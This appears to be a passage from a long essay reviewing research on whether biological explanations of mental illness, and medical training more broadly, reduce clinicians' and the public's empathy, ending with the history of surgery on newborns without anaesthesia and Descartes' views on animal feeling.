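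Psychologists call the first kind of explanation biogenetic and the second psychosocial. In three studies reported in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy* (Lebowitz and Ahn, 2014), biogenetic explanations seem to have made clinicians who treat mental illness less sympathetic. Weiner's theory about control and blame suggests the opposite, that sympathy should increase when people stop blaming patients for something they can't control. Some campaigners against stigma have favoured biogenetic explanations, hoping to end that blame.

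### What the clinicians felt

Lebowitz and Ahn posted invitations to psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians across the United States. Between 13 and 17 per cent responded. The first study had 132 participants and the second had 105.

Each clinician read about four fictitious patients. In the first study, two had schizophrenia and two had social phobia. In the second, two had major depression and two had obsessive-compulsive disorder. For each disorder, one patient's description included a biogenetic explanation and the other's a psychosocial one. For social phobia, the psychosocial explanation included bullying, negligent parents and a failure to learn to trust people, while the biogenetic one included low serotonin, an overactive amygdala and heredity. Lebowitz and Ahn varied which patient got which explanation, so differences in how likeable the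 patients were couldn't account for the results.

The clinicians then rated from one to seven how well each of 18 adjectives described their feelings about the patient. Six adjectives, including "warm", "compassionate" and "tender", measured empathic concern. Another six, including "alarmed" and "upset", measured personal distress, and the other six were filler. Batson and his colleagues had developed this method to separate the two feelings, so these studies come closer to measuring care than most of the research on free will.

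In both studies, clinicians felt less empathic concern for patients whose symptoms were explained biogenetically (p < 0.001). Psychiatrists reported less concern overall than clinicians without medical degrees, but the biogenetic explanation reduced concern in both groups.

Real case notes usually contain some of each kind of information, so a third study, with 106 clinicians, used explanations that combined four factors of one kind with one of the other. Clinicians still felt less empathic concern when biological factors predominated (p < 0.01). The effect was weaker, with an F statistic of 9.4, compared with 32.7 and 18.2 in the first two studies. F measures the size of a difference relative to random variation, and the three studies had similar numbers of participants.

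The psychosocial accounts did not cause clinicians more personal distress than the biogenetic ones, and for schizophrenia the biogenetic account caused more. So although bullying may be sadder to read about than serotonin, that probably doesn't fully explain the difference in empathy.

When clinicians read a biogenetic explanation, they also had less confidence in psychotherapy and, except for schizophrenia, more confidence in medication. Lebowitz and Ahn worry that this could reduce empathy further, because a psychiatrist who prescribes medication instead of talking with patients has less chance to get to know them.

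Lebowitz and Ahn point out that their studies compared biological explanations with life-history ones, so the biological explanations may have lowered empathy or the life-history ones may have raised it. Jarrett (2015) made the same criticism in *Psychologists and psychiatrists feel less empathy for patients*, a report for the British Psychological Society. Lebowitz and Ahn had deliberately left out a group that read no explanation, because those clinicians would also have known less about the patients.

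The studies didn't measure blame either. The clinicians may have blamed the patients less and still felt less empathy for them, or they may not have thought about blame at all. Clinicians don't have to assign responsibility, unlike the judges who shortened a fictional psychopath's sentence after reading biological testimony. The studies also didn't observe how anyone treated a real patient.

### Less blame and more fear

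Most other experiments have measured stigma among the general public. *The ‘side effects’ of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined 28 of them. *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) did the same for explanations that mentioned the brain, such as a chemical imbalance, but it excluded purely genetic ones and found only seven suitable experiments. The effects below are again in standard deviations (g), and a positive number means the biological explanation strengthened the attitude.

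| Attitude to people with mental disorders | All biogenetic explanations | Brain explanations only |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Belief that they are dangerous | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Desire to keep a distance | No typical effect | 0.22 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.26 | 0.32 |

These effects are small. Kvaale and colleagues warn that the effect on perceived danger may exist only because researchers selectively published striking results. Each figure for brain explanations comes from three to five experiments. All of them compared brain explanations with psychosocial ones, so, like Lebowitz and Ahn's, they can't show an absolute change. When Loughman and Haslam combined 19 surveys of what people already believed, they found no statistically significant link between brain explanations and blame, perceived danger or distance.

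Haslam and Kvaale call biogenetic explanations a mixed blessing. These explanations reduce blame because people think the patient can't help it, but they also encourage fear, avoidance and pessimism because people think something about the patient is permanently different.

The attitudes in the table are different from care. The brother could think the man was unlikely to recover, and even be a little afraid of his temper, yet still be moved by his misery. But avoiding someone makes sympathy less likely, since people seldom feel sorry for someone they never see or think about.

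### Why would biology make people colder?

The belief that something permanent sets patients apart is an example of essentialism, the assumption that members of a category share a hidden, fixed essence that makes them what they are. People often think of DNA as such an essence. They may come to see a man with a "depression gene" as a different kind of person from his brother.

Some research on addiction supports this account. *The Role of Genetic Explanations of Substance Use Disorders in Shaping Stigma* (Thijssen, Veeneman and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,126 people in which those who attributed alcohol dependence to biological causes blamed people with the condition less, but also saw them as more dangerous and more different from others. It also reviews a study by Siddiqui and Rutherford, in which stigma was more closely related to believing that addiction is a discrete category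 than to believing that it is biological.

Loughman and Haslam found no sign that brain explanations do less harm than genetic ones. They had thought brain explanations might be less harmful because many people know that brains change. They suggest that the public may imagine mental illness as a fixed fault in one place, even though neuroscientists describe widespread networks that adapt.

They also suggest that essentialism may be the wrong explanation. If people see the brain as the source of self-control, they may expect someone with a faulty brain to do anything at any moment. Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that biological explanations led clinicians to see patients as systems of interacting parts. That would be mechanistic dehumanisation, but they didn't test this.

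In an experiment on addiction with 2,795 participants, also reviewed by Thijssen and colleagues, participants blamed a drug user less if he had a genetic predisposition, but they didn't find him any more frightening or dangerous. If the predisposition reduced blame by making him seem less in control, this result gives some reason to doubt that seeming less in control is enough to make someone frightening. But participants may have assumed that every drug user in the experiment had little control over what he did.

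Pessimism about recovery could also reduce empathy, though the reason isn't obvious, since people often feel great tenderness for the dying. A clinician who expects a patient never to improve might feel useless and protect herself by thinking about him less. That would explain a gradual loss of warmth over years of practice better than it would explain the empathy ratings of someone who has just read a paragraph.

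The last possibility is that a biological explanation has little effect on sympathy, while a life story increases it. The distress ratings don't rule this out, because a story can make readers feel warmer toward the patient without upsetting them. On Byrnes's model, sympathy depends on briefly simulating what the other person feels. The psychiatrist can imagine being betrayed by a friend more easily than having low serotonin.

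An earlier experiment by the same researchers included the missing comparison. In *Combining Biomedical Accounts of Mental Disorders With Treatability Information*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2012) asked 249 people online about Gary, who had schizophrenia, and Paula, who had borderline personality disorder. Participants rated how willing they would be to do things such as work with each of them, live next door or become friends. Those who read that genes and brain abnormalities had caused the disorder were about as willing as those who read no explanation. Those who read about childhood trauma or other bad experiences were somewhat more willing, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

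*Causal Explanations, Treatability, and Mental Illness Stigma* (Elliott, Ragsdale and LaMotte, 2023), a larger study with a representative sample of 1,607 American adults, did find that a biological explanation made people more distant. Whatever the diagnosis, people who read that the cause was genetic were less willing to associate with the person described than people who read no explanation.

Psychosocial explanations, which point to a person's life experiences, don't always reduce stigma either. Thibodeau and Amberger (2019), in *When do psychosocial explanations of psychiatric problems increase stigma?*, found that a psychosocial explanation of schizophrenia led to no less stigma than a biomedical one, and to more stereotyped attitudes. Findings may conflict partly because "psychosocial" covers very different causes. Researchers often average these together, according to *The development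 and validation of the Social Attributions for Mental Illness (SAMI)*, but a reader might pity someone who was bereaved and be wary of someone who grew up with violence.

The evidence therefore suggests that genetic explanations make people slightly less willing to mix with patients than a neutral condition does. It is still unknown whether biological explanations also reduce warmth relative to a neutral condition, because the studies that measured warmth didn't include one.

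### Attempts to remove the harm

If pessimism is the problem, telling people about treatment should help. Lebowitz and Ahn's 2012 experiment tested this by adding a paragraph about effective treatments to some of the descriptions. Among participants who read a biological explanation, the average willingness to interact with Gary and Paula rose from 3.07 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale. Among those who read about bad experiences, it hardly changed, perhaps because people already assume that such problems are treatable. Lebowitz and Ahn couldn't say whether the paragraph would have worked as well without any explanation.

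Elliott, Ragsdale and LaMotte got a less encouraging result. When they told people that medication or psychotherapy could treat the illness, people became more optimistic about recovery but less willing to interact with the person who had it. Pessimism about recovery therefore can't be the only thing that keeps people away. Mentioning treatment may have made the illness seem more serious.

Other researchers have tried to correct the idea that biology is fixed. In 2013, Lebowitz, Ahn and Nolen-Hoeksema showed people with depression a short video explaining that experience influences the effects of genes and brain chemistry. Afterwards, they were less pessimistic about their own recovery. The video might also change how others see people with depression, but that would need a separate test.

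A more accurate explanation would mention both genes and circumstances. Thijssen and colleagues report that in Elliott, Ragsdale and LaMotte's experiment, a purely genetic explanation of alcohol or opioid addiction increased the desire for distance from people with the addiction, but a combined explanation did not. The proportions seem to matter, though. In Lebowitz and Ahn's third study, including one item of life history with four biological ones was not enough to close the gap in empathy.

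Thijssen and colleagues complain that in nearly all experiments on addiction, researchers tell participants either that genes caused the addiction or that they did not. Twin studies attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in people's risk of addiction to genetic differences, which leaves a large role for upbringing, poverty and the availability of drugs. An explanation that included both genes and environment might frighten people less, but Thijssen and colleagues point out that it might also reduce blame less.

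### Addiction clinics and national surveys

Many people regard addiction as a choice, which makes it a hard test of whether biological explanations reduce blame. Across the 11 studies that Thijssen and colleagues reviewed, genetic explanations were generally associated with less blame, but their effects on fear and social distance were inconsistent. In one experiment, a genetic explanation made people want more distance from someone with alcohol use disorder, while in another it made them want less.

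Professionals' attitudes may be harder to change. In *Implications of genetic attributions for addiction among addiction professionals* (2024), Lebowitz and two colleagues described a fictitious patient with an alcohol or gambling disorder to 385 addiction professionals. Telling them the disorder had a genetic cause made them rate it as more genetic, but did not significantly change their other attitudes. Those who already leaned towards genetic explanations blamed the patient less, but were more pessimistic about his recovery and had less confidence in psychotherapy.

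Similarly, *Exploring Scottish addiction services*, a survey of about 65 treatment staff, found that those who believed more strongly that addiction is a disease were more fatalistic about their patients and more likely to see them as dangerous. The causation behind such correlations could run either way. Someone who has watched the same patient relapse repeatedly has reason to be pessimistic, and may start to believe in the disease model as a result.

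If biological explanations made people more rejecting, attitudes should have worsened as these explanations spread. National surveys track attitudes over decades but can't isolate the cause of a change. Loughman and Haslam note that the public increasingly accepted biological explanations between 1990 and 2006, while acceptance of people with schizophrenia fell and acceptance of people with depression stayed the same. *Changes in mental illness stigma over 30 years* (Schomerus, Schindler and colleagues, 2022) found that in Germany, between 1990 and 2020, the desire for distance from people with schizophrenia grew in six of seven social situations, while the desire for distance from people with depression shrank in two. *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018* (Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues, 2021) found less rejection of people with depression by 2018,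 but no similar improvement for other disorders.

Biological explanations alone can't easily account for such different trends, and campaigns may matter too. In England, attitudes improved between 2008 and 2019, then deteriorated after the Time to Change campaign ended in 2021. In *One year later*, Ronaldson and Henderson (2026) found that knowledge and attitudes worsened again between 2023 and 2024, although people remained about as willing to interact with the people described in short stories about depression and schizophrenia.

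Personal contact seems to matter much more than beliefs about causes. *Lifestyle causal beliefs are associated with higher personal and perceived stigma* (Scholze, Reich and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 5,000 German adults about depression, using a stigma scale from 0 to 36. People who believed more strongly in biogenetic causes showed slightly less stigma, by about 0.4 points for each standard deviation of belief. Compared with people who had no connection to depression, those with a depressed relative or friend scored over two points lower, and those who treated or counselled depressed patients scored over three points lower. These professionals probably knew more about the biology of depression than most people, and they showed less stigma, although people who were already sympathetic may have been more likely to choose such work.

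### When the explanation applies to everyone

All these studies were about people with a disorder. How far their results extend to a mechanistic view of everyone depends on why biological explanations reduce empathy.

Essentialism, the view that mentally ill people are a fundamentally different kind of person, requires a contrast with healthy people. A psychiatrist can think of a man with depression as having a depressed brain only if she thinks other people have normal ones. If the man's brother learns that the same stress system governs them both, and that his own has been under less strain this year, he has no separate category to put the man in. On this account, a mechanistic view of everyone should do less harm than a mechanistic view of only the ill, and might even bring the ill closer to everyone else.

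If biological explanations reduce empathy by making patients seem less in control of their actions, the effect could spread to everyone, provided that people wrongly thought a causal explanation of behaviour means nobody is in control. They might then find their neighbours less dependable. If these explanations reduce empathy because they leave out the patient's life story, the effect would extend to anyone, healthy or not, whom others described only by their biology. That second effect would be easy to avoid, because an account of someone's stress hormones can also mention what he was worried about.

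Lebowitz and Ahn left open whether their findings would apply to physical illness. People don't expect a life story to explain most physical diseases, and they may see physical symptoms as less central to a person's identity than mental ones. Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that a biological explanation of a physical illness could even increase empathy, by removing any suspicion that the patient was to blame. Chronic back pain might be different because it can also have psychosocial causes, and a clinician who read about those might feel more empathy than one who read a biological explanation.

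Biological explanations can affect how people see and look after themselves. In an experiment described by Thijssen and colleagues, Dar-Nimrod and colleagues told some participants that they were genetically susceptible to alcoholism, though nobody had tested them. These participants felt less in control of their drinking but were more likely to sign up for a workshop on drinking responsibly.

People may also find it hard to apply a mechanistic view to a particular person. In *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*, Kim, Johnson, Ahn and Knobe propose that people accept biological explanations of a disorder in general but resist them for a specific person with specific symptoms. They had earlier found a similar tendency among practising clinicians. This resistance could limit any loss of sympathy, but it could also allow blame to return. In one study mentioned in *Exploring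 perceptions of genetic risk and the transmission of substance use disorders*, half the participants accepted that addiction is a brain disease, but few of them took that as a reason to judge addicts less harshly.

The American surveys suggest the same about alcohol dependence. According to Thijssen and colleagues, the share of people who attributed it to genes rose from 58 to 69 per cent, and the share who attributed it to bad character rose from 49 to 65 per cent. Since the later figures add up to well over 100 per cent, many people must have believed both. The man's brother might likewise tell everyone that depression is a disease of the brain and still think, when the man hangs up on him again, that he ought to pull himself together.

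## Do doctors lose empathy as they learn how bodies work?

Lebowitz and Ahn measured how clinicians felt just after reading a short biological explanation. Medical students study such explanations for years. The psychiatrist who diagnosed the man's depression, for example, had dissected a corpse, memorised the nerves of the arm and learned how kidneys filter blood before she looked after any patients. Researchers have often measured students' empathy during their training, so that training is a better test of whether mechanistic understanding erodes care.

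### The ideal of detached concern

Many doctors have thought they would work better if they felt less. The physician William Osler wrote in 1906 that doctors had to neutralise their emotions to see into their patients' inner lives, according to *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* (Thirioux, Birault and Jaafari, 2016). In 1963 the psychiatrist Harold Lief and the sociologist Renée Fox described how medical students acquire an attitude the two called detached concern. A doctor with this attitude is detached enough to think clearly and concerned enough to treat the patient considerately. The attitude resembles Strawson's objective attitude, and doctors can likewise use it as a refuge.

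The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argues that detachment makes care worse. She thinks doctors' emotional responses help them notice what matters to a patient, so a doctor who suppresses them understands less. She recommends "engaged curiosity", which *Empathy in patient care* describes as an emotionally engaged interest in learning how things look to the patient. A detached psychiatrist might correctly record that the man sleeps badly and enjoys nothing, but never hear about Graham. *Between scientific capital and emotional capital* (2026) adds that Halpern and another scholar, Shapiro, object to separating cognitive from affective empathy, because medical schools can then teach the cognitive kind and neglect the affective kind, which brings back detached concern.

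Some evidence supports Halpern. Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons*, cite research in which patients told empathic doctors more about their symptoms and the doctors made more accurate diagnoses. But the paper defines a doctor's empathy as understanding the patient, checking that understanding with the patient and acting on it helpfully. A doctor could do all of this without much warmth, so the research supports Halpern's view of curiosity better than her view of emotion.

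### A fall in the third year

The best-known evidence that medical students lose empathy comes from Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia. In *The devil is in the third year*, Hojat, Vergare and colleagues (2009) studied 456 students who had started in 2002 or 2004. They filled in an empathy questionnaire on orientation day and at the end of each of the four years. Their scores did not change significantly for two years, fell by the end of the third, and stayed lower until graduation. The pattern was similar for men and women and for students heading into different specialties. Only 121 students identified themselves on all five questionnaires, but the rest gave similar results.

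The table shows the average scores given in *Clarifying changes in student empathy throughout medical school*, a 2016 review by Ferreira-Valente, Monteiro and colleagues, beside those from a larger American study by Chen and colleagues (2012).

| Stage of training | Hojat and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 114.3 | 113.0 |
| First year | 115.8 | 114.6 |
| Second year | 115.7 | 116.0 |
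| Third year | 108.5 | 114.2 |
| Fourth year | 110.5 | 113.3 |

Both studies used the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which Hojat's group designed for medicine. Students rate 20 statements from one to seven, so totals run from 20 to 140. Ten statements are about taking the patient's perspective, eight are about compassionate care and two are about standing in the patient's shoes, according to *Searching for the erosion of empathy in medical undergraduate students* (Blanco, Caballero and colleagues, 2020). Many are about doctors in general, such as whether they should try to see things as their patients do, or whether patients' feelings make any difference to treatment. A student could therefore lose points by changing her mind about what makes treatment work, even if she felt just as sorry for her patients as before.

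Hojat's students lost 7.2 points in their third year, or about a third of a point per statement. According to Ferreira-Valente and colleagues, Colliver and others argued in 2010 that changes this small in students' self-ratings may not show up in how they treat people. The fall looks bigger when compared with the variation between students, reaching about 0.7 standard deviations at its lowest, though by graduation the students were only about 0.4 below where they had started. Chen's students gained three points and then lost nearly all of them.

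Colliver was right to worry about self-report. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy* (Andersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which third-year students rated themselves lower on the Jefferson scale than students in the year below did, but observers rated the third-years higher. *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025) describes a course on empathy and professionalism at the University of Navarra in Spain. Actors playing patients found students who had taken the course more empathic than students who had not, but the two groups rated themselves about the same. Students who have learned to notice when they fail a patient may give themselves lower ratings for it. Observers can be wrong too, because some students may have learned which sympathetic phrases please an examiner.

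### How general is the decline?

Neumann and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2010. Nine of 11 studies of medical students found a significant decline in empathy, as did all seven studies of residents, the qualified doctors who are training in a specialty. All 18 studies relied on self-assessment.

Later results are much more mixed. Ferreira-Valente and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 13 countries, and empathy rose or did not change significantly in 12 of the studies. Andersen and colleagues found lower empathy scores in 14 of 30 studies.

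Part of the disagreement is about questionnaires. In 2019 Spatoula, Panagopoulou and Montgomery combined 12 studies with 4,906 participants in total. Across the years of medical school, scores on the Jefferson scale changed by 0.83 standard deviations, while scores on other scales changed by 0.10, which was not statistically significant. In a single study, Smith and colleagues had found that students' scores fell on the Jefferson scale but rose on a questionnaire about cognitive and affective empathy. The students also got better at recognising other people's emotions.

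The choice of questionnaire can't explain all the differences between studies, because results also vary among those that use the Jefferson scale. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Empathy Changes In Medical Students* combined 39 papers that used it and found practically no change overall. American students' scores fell by an average of 1.13 points, while other students' scores rose slightly, though not significantly. Medical students learn much the same physiology in the United States as elsewhere, so if American students do lose a little more empathy, something else about their training or their lives is probably responsible.

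### Lectures or wards?

If learning how bodies work made students care less, their empathy scores should fall while they are learning it. American medical students have traditionally spent two years on subjects such as anatomy and physiology before starting work on the wards. During those two years, scores did not fall among Hojat's students and rose among Chen's. Scores fell in both groups only after the students began looking after patients.

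Two recent European studies also count against the mechanistic explanation. *Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays* (2025) followed 1,667 students in Lausanne. Their Jefferson scores rose until the fourth year of a six-year course and then levelled off. They also got steadily better at identifying emotions in short videos of actors. This test doesn't rely on students' ratings of themselves, but it measures whether they can recognise feelings, not whether they care about them. At Navarra, Díez and colleagues found no change in scores between the start of the first year and the start of the third, then a rise of about seven points by the end of the sixth.

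A study from Shanghai is harder to interpret. In *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among chinese medical students*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 104 students at Fudan University and reported that fifth-years scored 11.57 points lower on the Jefferson scale than first-years. They mainly blame the pressures of the clinical internship, which fills the fifth year. But compared with first-years, second-years scored about the same and third-years already scored 6.29 points lower. Li and colleagues surveyed students each October from 2019, and they explain that third-years do not start clinical courses and bedside teaching until their second semester. The lower third-year scores therefore came after a year of basic medical science and almost no contact with patients, which is when the mechanistic explanation predicts a fall.

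The evidence for that early fall is weak. The difference between second- and third-years narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.088). Li and colleagues also adjusted their figures for age, and found that students aged 20 to 22 scored 5.65 points higher than younger ones. On these figures, the score of a student who turned 20 between the second-year and third-year surveys would hardly have changed. The adjustment also exaggerates the later fall, since a student who entered at 18 and was 22 in the fifth year would have lost about six points rather than the age-adjusted eleven and a half.

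Timing alone can't rule out a delayed effect, because the biology students learn in lectures might change how they see people only once they have patients. If so, students who know the same biology should lose empathy wherever they begin clinical work, but they don't. At Navarra, scores rose by over two points during the first clinical placement, before the students had attended any of the university's empathy workshops. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* followed 493 students at an American school where they meet patients from early in the course, and found that they were at least as empathic at the end as at the beginning. These schools may attract unusual students, and those who keep answering empathy questionnaires may be more interested in empathy than their classmates. Even so, biology and ward work together do not reliably produce a decline.

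### What happens on the wards

*Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?* (Howick, Dudko and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies, mostly interviews, that asked students for their own explanations. A stressful working culture came up in 15 of the studies, the example set by senior doctors in 12, the priority that teachers gave to biomedical knowledge in 10, and students' efforts to keep a professional distance in 9. These counts don't measure how much each explanation matters, and students may be wrong about what changed them.

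The ten studies that mention biomedical knowledge give the mechanistic explanation some support. One student said that memorizing facts and treating everything as just another case "definitely hinders empathy". *Medical student reporting of factors affecting pre-clerkship changes in empathy* (Sheikh, Carpenter and Wee, 2013) reports similar views from 12 Canadian second-year students who had not yet started on the wards. The students said they had begun to focus on the disease process and found it harder to see the patient's perspective. They also said they had become more aware of how illness affects people's lives.

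Both complaints are about where students direct their attention. Knowing more about a disease can make empathy easier. Howick and colleagues quote a student who had to examine a young woman her own age, newly diagnosed with lupus. The patient asked about her long-term prospects and whether she could have children, and started to cry. The student knew little about the disease and had never thought seriously about pregnancy or chronic illness in young people, and she found it very difficult to understand the patient or respond to her. A student who knew more about lupus might have understood at once what the patient feared.

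Senior doctors teach emotional distance by example, and students learn to see it as part of being a professional. One student tried to avoid thoughts like "What if it was me, or my sister". On Byrnes's model, such a thought could have set off the brief simulation that sympathy depends on. Her knowledge of the patient's body did not require her to avoid it.

Distress may also come before the mechanistic view. Neumann and colleagues suggest that students who first encounter serious illness and death may identify too closely with patients, become distressed, and protect themselves by dehumanising them. Students may also feel overwhelmed by their new responsibility for patients and react by concentrating on "molecules, organs, reports, and data". Like the exhausted carer who starts to describe patients as malfunctioning systems, they would be using biology to escape distress they already felt.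 Eight of the studies in Neumann's review linked lower empathy to distress such as burnout or depression. The decline among residents also fits this explanation better than the mechanistic one, because residents learned most of their basic science years earlier but are working long hours with too little sleep.

Medical students who are struggling don't always become cold. *Comparison of empathy profiles of medical students* (Schrötter, Kropp and Müller, 2024) compared German students in their first and ninth semesters. The ninth-semester students tended mostly towards what the researchers call unreflected, burdensome empathy, and a distancing profile was less typical of them. Many students well into their clinical training still seem to feel a great deal for patients but lack a good way to handle it.

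### Doctors watching needles

Brain recordings avoid some of the problems of questionnaires. In *Expertise modulates the perception of pain in others* (2007), Cheng and colleagues scanned doctors who practised acupuncture and people who did not while they watched needles going into hands, feet and mouths. Each group had 14 people, who also watched cotton buds touching the same places, according to a conference presentation of the study by Chou, Cheng and colleagues. In the comparison group, watching the needles activated regions that also respond to a person's own pain, including the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. In the acupuncturists, it instead activated regions involved in controlling emotion and in thinking about other minds.

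Under Jack's theory that mechanical thinking suppresses social thinking, activity in the regions for thinking about minds should have fallen if the acupuncturists had been viewing the patients merely as physical objects.

Functional MRI is too slow to show when doctors' responses to pain diverge from other people's, so Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 doctors and 15 other people. Both groups looked at pictures of body parts being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton bud. The comparison group's responses to the two kinds of picture differed within about 0.14 seconds, and again at around 0.4 seconds. The doctors showed neither difference. Decety and colleagues concluded that doctors damp their response almost as soon as it begins, which may protect them from distress and leave them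 freer to help.

The doctors rated the pain at 3.3 on a ten-point scale, and the other participants rated it at 6.6. A simpler explanation for this gap may be that people who give injections every week have learned that a small needle doesn't hurt very much. If so, the doctors might still wince at a hand caught in a car door. *The Influence of Medical Professional Knowledge on Empathy for Pain* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also found that people trained in acupuncture gave lower ratings to pictures of needles, but it did not test pain outside medicine either.

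None of this shows that doctors care less. Decety's two groups scored almost the same on empathic concern in a general questionnaire, 20.9 for the doctors and 21.3 for the others. Xie's two groups did not differ significantly in general empathy either.

*Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* (Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues, 2021) used videos of faces in pain, which a doctor can't judge from experience with needles. Fifth- and sixth-year medical students rated the pain lower than first- and second-years did, but about the same as people with no medical training. The first- and second-years rated it higher than the untrained people did, so new students may have been unusually sensitive, and the older ones may only have returned to normal. In a second experiment, senior students' ratings did not differ from those of untrained people, but their insula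 and cingulate cortex responded less strongly to more painful expressions.

Pictures and videos also leave out the relationship with a patient. Harvard Gazette's *Doctors can feel their patients pain* (2013) describes an experiment that came closer to real treatment. Researchers applied painful heat to doctors' forearms during a brain scan to find out which regions responded. The doctors then met a patient and treated them with a sham device that the doctors believed relieved pain. As the headline suggests, treating another person's pain seems to involve some of the doctor's own responses to pain, so doctors who don't respond to a photograph may still respond to a patient.

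### Distance for the length of a task

Omar Haque and Adam Waytz argue in *Dehumanization in Medicine* (2012) that some mechanistic thinking helps patients. A doctor may diagnose an illness more easily if she breaks the body down into interacting systems, and she may need to feel less in order to cut into someone. *Walking a fine line* likewise warns that a doctor who shares too much of her patients' pain risks stress, exhaustion and ineffective care. But Haque and Waytz see no such use in other dehumanising habits, such as calling patients by their diseases.

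A doctor who sees a patient as a mechanism only while operating has not lost her concern for him. To tell this temporary stance from a lasting loss, researchers would have to measure the same doctors during such tasks, afterwards, and away from work. The nearest evidence comes from questionnaires about empathy in everyday life. In Shanghai, students' scores on one of these stayed the same while their Jefferson scores fell. A British study by Quince and colleagues, described by Ferreira-Valente and colleagues, measured empathic concern separately. Women's scores did not change significantly during medical school, and men's average was 19.4 in the first year and 19.0 in the sixth. At Navarra, empathic concern increased.

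These results suggest that most students remain about as warm as they were, though a general questionnaire might not detect coldness that appears only at work. Such coldness would still be bad for patients, who see their doctors only there. The lower scores in Hojat's study lasted until graduation, too long for a single task to explain, but students move from one demanding task to the next and may never have a reason to drop the stance.

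Detachment can also carry over to tasks it doesn't suit. Dirupo and colleagues cite evidence that health workers systematically underestimate patients' pain, especially in women and people from ethnic minorities, and that many patients get too little pain relief. A doctor who has learned not to react to pain while putting in a drip may be just as detached when deciding whether the patient needs morphine.

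In the experiments, participants saw how much pain the person in each video had reported, along with the average rating from a group of doctors. Half an hour later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to rate the videos again. Participants tended to raise their ratings when the person had reported more pain than they had first estimated, with no significant difference between senior medical students and everyone else.

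## When has calling a reaction mechanical cost someone protection?

Into the 1980s, many doctors believed that newborn babies didn't feel pain, or didn't feel it as older people do, and that a baby's flinch from a needle was only a muscle reflex. Surgeons often operated on babies with little or no anaesthetic.

When someone burns a hand on a kettle, a reflex pulls it away before they feel anything. The reflex is entirely mechanical, but the burn still hurts. Finding the mechanism behind a reaction is therefore not enough to show that nobody feels anything.

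### Surgery on newborns

According to *The fetal pain paradox*, a paper on whether fetuses feel pain, early studies of neural development concluded that newborns lacked the brain structures and connections that pain requires. This was one reason doctors disregarded visible signs of pain in newborns during invasive bedside procedures.

Doctors also worried about the drugs, and *Frontiers in Pain Research* mentions a belief that anaesthetics damaged the heart. Many anaesthetists gave newborns only nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a drug that paralysed their muscles. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain* calls this the Liverpool technique. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report in which 77 per cent of babies who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received either that combination or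 the paralysing drug alone. A paralysed baby can't cry or pull away, so the drug also hid reactions that might have made a surgeon doubt the theory.

Accounts differ on which reason mattered more. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, says that doctors cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988), which tested the practice, also blamed concern about side effects. It was written while the practice was still widespread, so its explanation deserves some weight. But the two reasons reinforced each other, because a doctor who thinks a baby feels nothing has much less reason to accept the risks of a drug that prevents pain.

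In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues tested whether the drugs were worth the risk. Sixteen premature babies received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug for the operation to close the blood vessel. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received the opioid fentanyl, at 10 micrograms per kilogram. The other eight had much stronger stress responses, with larger changes in blood sugar, adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other hormones. Two and three days later, their urine contained more of a substance that the body releases when it breaks down muscle. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications and needed more help with breathing.

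In a second trial, Anand's group studied 36 newborns having other kinds of surgery. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug. Those who also received the anaesthetic gas halothane had lower peaks of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol.

Neither trial measured pain. A sceptic could have called the surge of hormones another reflex, and fentanyl might suppress it even in a patient who feels nothing. But the small fentanyl trial gave doctors a reason to change their practice without settling whether the babies felt pain. They had withheld strong anaesthetics to keep babies safe, and the babies who went without fared worse.

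Parents also pressed for change. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives part of the credit to Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. Lawson made the lack of pain relief for infants widely known. Hospitals now have protocols for assessing and treating newborns' pain.

### Descartes and the animal machine

René Descartes had a different reason for thinking that animals feel nothing. Hatfield explains in *Animals* that Descartes thought sensation and feeling could arise only in a mind, which he took to be an immaterial substance. He also denied that animals had minds.

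Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, argued that this common reading treats several separate claims as one. Descartes did say that animals are machines and automata, and that they lack thought, language and self-consciousness. None of this implies that they feel nothing. He called the human body a machine in the same sense, and he obviously didn't think that people are numb. He used the moving statues in royal fountains of his time to argue that internal machinery can produce complicated movements, even ones that look like the work of a spirit. One such statue was a Neptune that threatened visitors with its trident when they stepped on a hidden button.

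Cottingham also found passages in which Descartes seems to grant animals feelings. Descartes wrote that when a magpie has learned to greet its mistress for titbits, the greeting expresses its hope of food. In 1649 he told the English philosopher Henry More that he denied animals thought but not sensation, "in so far as it depends on a bodily organ".

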